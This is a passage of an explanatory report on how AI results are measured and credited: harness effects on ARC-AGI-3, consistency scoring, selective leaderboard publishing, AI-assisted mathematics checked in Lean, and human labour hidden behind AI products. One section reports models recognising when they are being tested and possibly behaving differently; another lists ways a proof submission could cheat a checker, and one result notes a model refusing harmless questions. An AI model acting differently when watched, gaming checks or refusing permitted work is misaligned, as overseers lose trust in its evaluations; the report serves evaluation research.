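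The harness also limited the list of moves, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 grids would fit, while a long level can take a person 50 actions. By the later levels, which count most, the model could no longer see the early ones, where the game introduces its rules.

OpenAI's first setting keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next. The second, called compaction, replaces old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

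Both runs used the same model on the same public games. The 25-point gain therefore can't be explained by those games being easier than the private ones, or by anyone being able to practise on them. But OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it doesn't say how much each setting contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize made the comparison itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using 55 private games that it reserves for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, saves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

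| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
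| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points, which is a fairer measure of the harness's effect.

Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. With effort at none, there should be little private reasoning to save, so most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the history.

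The same explanation could also explain an odd result in the standard column, where Astra did worse with low effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't say why, but a model that isn't reasoning privately may do more of its thinking in its visible notes, which are all the standard harness keeps.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish.

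### Which score is right

ARC Prize argues for the standard harness partly on grounds of fairness. If every model gets the same simple interface, a difference in score can't come from one company building better software around its model.

The foundation also wants to keep human ingenuity out of the result. During early testing, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% score depended heavily on its designers' ingenuity.

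OpenAI argues that people use its models with the memory settings on, so a test with them off measures a system that hardly anyone uses. The objection to the Duke harness is much weaker against these settings, because saving the model's reasoning and summarising old messages help with any long task. The settings contain nothing about the games, and any developer can turn them on.

A common interface may also favor some models. When the harness deletes saved reasoning, a model that learned in training to rely on it loses more performance than a model that learned to write good notes. The standard ranking therefore partly reflects how well each model suits the standard harness.

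The adapter score is the right evidence for the claim that Astra can play these games as efficiently as people, and the 62.7% doesn't refute that claim. The standard score is more useful for judging whether Astra is better at the games than another company's model, provided that model was also tested with the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and says that neither means Astra is an AGI.

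Soon after the launch, news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake in its own launch coverage. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the difference between the models was 55 points rather than 92. The other 37 points came from changing the harness and the effort setting, and OpenAI's July experiment suggests that the older model would have gained from the adapter too.

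This mistake is still easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without saying which harness each score came from. By November 2026 the column also included 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for judging which model is better.

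### Harness effects in other tests

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because its games are long and depend heavily on memory. Results from coding tests are mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point gap is more than twice the two to four points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models.

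A larger experiment found that the harness had a much smaller effect. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaner version of the same benchmark, researchers ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Variance is a squared measure, which makes small effects look smaller. If about half the runs succeeded, 0.3% would mean that the harnesses' success rates typically differed from their average by about three percentage points, and 2.7% would mean about eight points for models. The harness had a larger effect on how much text the models used. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as much per solved task in one harness as in another.

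Changing the harness can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a website-use test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research, though the margins of error were wide.

Some apparent harness effects come from a faulty connection between the harness and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. It also compares harness changes with plain reruns, because the same system's score can vary between identical runs. It found no harness that was consistently best across models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations of models and harnesses, reached a similar conclusion and found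 that the best harness also depends on the task. Testers therefore have to rerun the model to account for a change of harness, because they can't correct the score by adding a fixed number of points.

### One success and consistent success

Even in a single harness, the score depends on how often the model has to succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 original questions and three close variants of each, 544 in total. At least one earlier model had answered each question wrong at least once, and at least three out of four people had answered each original correctly. The researchers then put every question to each of 18 newer models six times.

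The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The top five averaged 86% on this stricter score.

Suppose a model gets a question right on five of six tries. Its single-try score is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four chosen answers are right is 5/15, or 33%. The strict score multiplies the chances for the four versions, so one unreliable version can greatly lower the score for the whole set.

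If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. A low strict score can therefore mean that a model is erratic, or that it reliably fails one version of a question.

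Small differences between models on a single try became large on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score, partly because it sometimes refused to answer harmless questions. More reasoning improved consistency. When Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort setting went from low to maximum, its strict score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries stayed close to 100%.

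The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time. This figure can be compared only roughly with the models' 96% to 98%, because the models also answered the variants. Each person answered each question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

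The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who can test the output and try again may be happy with one success in four. A company that wants software to process invoices overnight with nobody watching needs the strict score.

### Publishing the best of many results

Developers often test several versions of a model and publish one result. This can inflate the score even if every test is fair.

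The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let developers test unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

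Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good. Each rating is then the same true value plus a random error, because only a limited number of people voted. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ, a single rating has a 2.3% chance of coming out more than 2σ too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half. The expected value of the highest error is

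*E* = σ ∫ 27 *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0σ

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of it that lies below *x*. A developer who publishes only the best rating should therefore expect it to be about two standard errors above the truth, although the chosen variant is no better than the other 26.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose which of the two ratings to publish still gains 17 points without improving the model.

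LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree more about the size of the effect. A 95% margin of 20 points means a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is reasonable if there are more votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much bigger gains, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

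Both sides have something at stake, since several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena fairly points out that variants usually do differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest rating tends to pick a better model. Only the part of the gain that comes from noise is false, and it disappears as new people vote. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of its rules, still allows developers to test several private variants, but the site marks the rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which is usually after the launch announcement.

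Benchmarks with fixed questions have the same problem if a developer runs the test several times. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 launch post after publishing it. A rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell how many others there were.

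### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta announced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that Llama 4 Maverick was available to download, and that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. But the experimental version wasn't the one that people could download.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please voters. The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

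The drop in rank may exaggerate the difference, since many models had similar ratings. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. However, Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

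The tested model did receive a rating of 1417, but the rating misled readers who took it to describe the model they could download. To prevent this, Arena now requires developers who preview a model on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also respond to the conditions of a test. Test questions often look different from ordinary requests, and the model may detect the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models that used a probe, a simple statistical classifier trained to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones based on a model's internal activity. Given one of each, the probe picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for all six models, compared with 50% for guessing.

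This shows that the models carry information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises other work on the question. In one study, by Knecht and colleagues, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Still, at least one outside evaluator has declined to give its verdict on a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

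How much a model's awareness of being tested affects the evidence depends on the claim. If a model solves a hard, new problem, it had to find the solution whether or not it knew it was being tested. Awareness can distort tests of conduct more. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, warns that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that a simulation has no real consequences, so the result could make its conduct look better or worse than it is.

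Claims that a model can't do something become even harder to support if the model can recognise a test, because it may then not do its best. Testers already had to assume that their set-up wasn't holding the model back. That assumption can be badly wrong, as on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when only the set-up changed.

Good elicitation can at least address problems with the set-up. Testers can use the settings the developer recommends and read the failed attempts, which is how OpenAI noticed that its model was forgetting the game. They can then try other harnesses and bigger budgets, and report how much each one raised the score. If the score is still rising when testing stops, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If it has stopped rising across several harnesses, a claim that the model can't do the task is much more believable, although it still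 assumes that the model was trying.

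## Discoveries credited to AI and the human share in them

Benchmark designers choose the tasks before they run the system, but people usually hear about the problem behind a reported discovery only because the system solved it. Such reports resemble case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes one patient who recovered after a new treatment. A case report can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or what caused it. Mathematics is the clearest field for studying discoveries credited to AI, because anyone with the right training can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it.

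### What the reports leave out

Terence Tao discussed this evidence in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) presents the lecture on video, and Tao published it as an essay the next month. He names four weaknesses in the evidence: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, an unknown amount of human guidance, and overlap between the answer and earlier literature. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

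Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth weakness, which is that different models rarely get the same problems under the same conditions. A report of a discovery therefore doesn't show whether another model could also have made it, or when AI first became able to.

When a result is described as "solved by AI", people may still have guided it by selecting answers or writing detailed prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its answers in the first, informal round of First Proof were the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. In another case, OpenAI published the prompt behind a successful proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt also included instructions to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel. These instructions contain no mathematical ideas,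 but the model might not have produced the proof if given only the question.

Even a published cost figure can be unclear. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the total number of tokens (fragments of text) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, which could make the total ten times as large. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent such sums on without solving them.

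### Three cases

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions, and Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

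Overlap with the literature is enough to refute Weil's claim, whatever the answers to the other four questions. GPT-5 still did something useful, since a forgotten paper with an unfamiliar title can be hard to find, but finding a paper is a different capability from proving a theorem.

The second case was a real discovery. In 1946, Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed in a plane. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, eventually staying below *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this, which means that for some fixed δ above zero there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) such pairs.

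The disproof is correct, and others have since formalised it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But the report answers most of Tao's questions poorly. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cites OpenAI's statement that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but doesn't give the number the model failed to solve. The newsletter Natural 20 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the exact prompts, the number of attempts, the computing cost or the model's name. No other model was given a comparable chance to solve the problem.

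The human share is partly known. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI withheld the model's original output and published a rewritten summary of its reasoning and a proof rewritten by mathematicians. OpenAI says the central idea came from the model and people improved the presentation. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without the original output.

The result also overlaps only partly with earlier work. Nobody had solved the problem before, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the mathematical tools as existing ones in a new application. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, agrees that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new and says it "executed like an amazing mathematician". Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

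The third case concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A polynomial map moves each point to a new one by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic.

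A counterexample like this is easy to check. A computer algebra program can confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. This shows that the conjecture is false, regardless of who found the formula. But the formula contains no record of the failed attempts, the cost or Alpöge's own suggestions, so the account of Claude's part in the discovery depends on his statement.

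### What a proof in Lean settles

Few open problems have an answer as easy to check as a single formula. Most require a long argument that a referee may need weeks to follow. Lean lets a computer check the argument.

In an ordinary paper, the author can write "it follows easily that" and trust the reader to fill in the step. A Lean proof must include every step, down to the axioms or to results in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already formalised. Lean treats a statement as a kind of specification that the proof has to meet. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that the proof meets it under a fixed set of logical rules. The author can use any software to write the proof, including an AI model that makes mistakes, because the kernel rejects a proof with an invalid step.

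Formalizing a proof can take an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares the 18-page written disproof of the unit distance conjecture with the Lean version, which had 1.2 million lines of code. The Lean version was so long mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Mathlib, while the written proof could cite it.

A submission can also follow every rule of logic but prove something other than the intended statement. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this by checking an untrusted submission against a trusted copy of the statement. Suppose the problem is to prove that infinitely many numbers have some property. The submission might prove a similar but easier theorem, so Comparator requires its statement to be identical to the trusted one. The submission might instead keep the statement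 but redefine the property to hold for every number, so Comparator also compares every definition that the statement depends on.

Another trick is to assume the result. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the placeholder `sorry`, or declare any statement an axiom. Comparator rejects both because it allows only Lean's three standard axioms and counts `sorry` as an extra one. A submission could also switch off the kernel's checks or run code that tampers with the verdict. Comparator therefore compiles the submission in a sealed-off part of the computer, then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

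Even after these checks, one still has to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox, and the person who translated the problem into Lean. The translation can be the weakest part. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on Erdős problem 741, which uses the word "density", a term mathematicians define in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. All the proofs were valid, but somebody had to decide which definition Erdős meant.

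Checking that a theorem's statement has been translated correctly into Lean is usually much less work than checking its proof. In October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a 199-page paper proving that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a mathematician who knows Lean can read it and decide whether it matches the paper's claim.

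When a proof passes these checks and its statement is faithful, the theorem is proved. But the kernel does not check whether a student or an AI model wrote the proof, how many attempts it took, or whether it is new. If GPT-5 had translated the papers it found in October 2025 into Lean, the proofs could have passed, but the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems would still have been false.

Tao also worries that a proof may pass while no human understands it. The Erdős problems site already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for the argument, and in several cases the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to.

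### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős to replace scattered reports with a controlled test on open problems. Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, choosing conjectures he considered interesting and difficult enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard.

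Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, and Comparator determines whether the proof counts. The model has no internet access or human guidance, but it has mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Every model gets the same tools, and Epoch AI publishes the code.

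This design deals with four of the five weaknesses. A proof of an open problem may still overlap with the literature, because it may consist mostly of known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

The first test included five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, and each took less than a day.

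Adamczewski and Bloom disallowed a third solution, to problem 1, after recalculating the costs and finding that it had cost $405, above the $300 limit. Astra's prices weren't public yet when it made its attempts, so the software had metered its spending at a cheaper model's rates, and the attempts ran on nearly twice the intended budget.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different sums, counting the empty selection as zero. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 16 different sums, but the largest is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ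 as one likes if *n* is large enough.

A result of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, with no overlap, the same model would solve both half the time. Further runs strengthened the evidence. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its completed attempts and problem 126 in all four, while each of the other models had failed its single attempt at each problem.

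Those runs were part of a less systematic series with bigger budgets and various settings. Across the series, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved none of another 56, despite two to five completed attempts at each and 172 in total. All the runs together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official test. Counting only the successful runs would have put the cost of solving problem 74 as low as $47.

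The low scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but use up its $300 budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean.

According to the running list for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) by 29 October 2026. The list includes solutions from Epoch AI's own runs and from anyone else, with or without AI, so the 25% is not any model's score under the benchmark's rules. Many of the solutions came from a large set of results that OpenAI had released earlier that month.

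### Success rates outside a fixed test

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined that release, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Unusually, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, which was about 4,000. The company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or about 6% of the problems posed.

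OpenAI also reported that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost between $100 and $1,000. It gave much less information about human guidance, providing prompts for only ten of the proofs. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

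The success rate depends heavily on which problems the model gets. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, 2026) picked 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, so that neither fame nor a previous success could influence the choice. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unsolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and finally to GPT-6 Astra Pro, along with the earlier attempts. The models offered answers to 125 conjectures, 70 of them counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median attempt cost less than $2.

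No experts checked these answers. A second copy of the same model accepted 84% of them, or about 105, which would be a success rate of just over half. That rate probably overstates the mathematical achievement. Of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds, a model classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf", the kind of example a specialist would try first. Some exploited careless wording. One, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample", was a graph with a single point and no lines, a case that whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude.

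Lean would not have prevented this. If the formal statement has the same careless wording, a trivial counterexample still disproves it, and only a person who knows what the authors meant can judge whether the result matters.

### Expert referees in First Proof

First Proof relies on people for this judgement. In its second round, Abouzaid and colleagues had thirty experts grade the 39 submissions on correctness, novelty, clarity and proper credit, but a correct and comprehensible proof could pass no matter how bad its citations were.

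The referees caught mistakes that a quick reader would miss. For the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. Lean would also have caught this, because the model would have had to prove the theorem. But Lean could not have detected that several solutions to another problem used a mathematician's argument without crediting him.

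The organisers also published what each system cost to run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, and the three academic harnesses cost between about $1,000 and $4,800. Higher spending could bring better results. *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by the team behind one harness, reports that the harness solved six of the nine problems analysed, compared with four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Together, the five systems solved all ten. Credit for earlier work was still a problem, and the referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

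| | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, second round | First Proof, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 68 open conjectures | 10 solved but unpublished | 10 solved but unpublished |
| Longest known proof | None known | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Time limit | 72 hours per problem | 24 hours for the set | 24 hours for the set |
| Who checks | Lean and Comparator | 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
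| Best single system | 3% | Not comparable across all ten | 90% |

Astra's 70% in First Proof and 3% in FrontierMath Erdős are both fair results. First Proof's problems had known solutions that fit in 12 pages, so the organisers knew they could be solved. Mathematicians had failed for decades to resolve many of the Erdős conjectures, and a solution had to be written in Lean. Both tests also have practical weaknesses. The judgements of First Proof's referees are partly subjective, and the organisers need a new panel for every round. Comparator can check any number of submissions with little effort, but it returns only a pass or a fail.

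### Recording what people and machines contributed

Mathematicians have begun to write rules for disclosing AI use. Tao recommends the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of 23 recommendations from June 2026 that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Under the declaration, authors should include a section on the tools and computing resources they used, try to find and credit the sources behind a result, and say so when they can't.

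Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of this increase may come from authors who were already using AI and have started to disclose it.

There is less agreement about who should get the credit. The Leiden Declaration reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. OpenAI objects in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has also questioned a strict human-only rule, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

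These positions are easier to reconcile if a paper separates responsibility for a result from its origin. A person can take responsibility for a proof, answer questions about it and correct it, while stating plainly that a model found the main idea. As a demanding test of responsibility, Tao suggests that authors publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it with proper attribution. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it.

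The categories "human" and "AI" are also too broad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes the people who build the tools, those who use them to solve a problem, and those who understand the solution and explain it to others. In the unit distance case, OpenAI's staff built and ran the model, and outside mathematicians worked out what the proof meant. Saying "AI solved the problem" leaves out both groups, though crediting them does not imply that either supplied the central idea.

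Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes grading a result's autonomy and its novelty on separate scales. This would prevent a common confusion between the two, since a model can produce a trivial result without help or contribute to a major one under close guidance. It also proposes a "human-AI interaction card", a short record of the exchanges between people and the model that led to the result.

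In an informal experiment in the summer of 2026, First Proof let anyone try a few extra problems with any system and asked for a full transcript of the interaction with the AI, including all human involvement, and a record of the resources used. Unlike a single grade for autonomy, a transcript lets readers judge for themselves whether a prompt was encouragement or a mathematical hint. But the organisers did not verify the transcripts, and a participant could have left out earlier sessions or failed runs. In the formal rounds, the organisers avoided this problem by running the systems themselves, but nobody can do that for a discovery that has already been made.

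## Human labour behind AI products and in training data

People can contribute to an AI product in three ways. They can do the task themselves, out of the customer's sight, or step in when the software fails or refers a task to them. They can also write and grade the examples the model was trained on, months before anyone used it.

A mathematical proof is valid whoever wrote it, but the value of a commercial AI service often depends on whether software does the work, because investors are paying for software that can serve more customers without more staff. If people secretly do the task, the results don't support the claim that the software can do it. If people step in occasionally, the claim may be mostly true, and a buyer needs to know how often they do. Human work on training data doesn't make a system less autonomous in use, but it matters to anyone inferring from one skill that the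 system could easily learn another.

### The charges against Nate's founder

Nate was a New York company with a shopping app. A user who found a pair of shoes on a retailer's website could tap "buy", and the app would choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did all this. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued him for fraud, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger pleaded not guilty and both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, so the government's allegations were still unproven then.

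According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. He answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and main sites. The SEC alleges that workers, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were then placing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

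Saniger gave the 93% to 97% figure on the assumption that Nate's users represented the entire world. That was a warning sign, because it meant the figure described hypothetical customers and was not a count of real orders.

The same investor had successfully bought shoes through the app. This was weak evidence of automation, because the shoes would arrive whether software or a person filled in the form. The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations, and that staff had a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so they could complete investors' orders quickly. Saniger had told another investor that an order took 10 seconds on average. A person needs much longer, so an investor would have learned more by timing several orders from an email address that Nate didn't recognise.

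Most of Nate's employees didn't know either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard of automation rates and called the data a trade secret. In the autumn of 2021, Nate began using "bots", simple programs that can buy only from websites they have been set up for. The bots automated a significant share of orders, but they weren't the AI Saniger had described to investors.

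In June 2022, the news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Quinn Emanuel report that, after the article, Saniger allegedly said Nate used people only to manage payment risk, label data, help train the AI and complete purchases in certain "edge cases". Many honest AI companies could say the same, so an outsider learns little from knowing that a company employs people and has to find out which work they do.

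### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), published in January, sets out findings against the company. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them.

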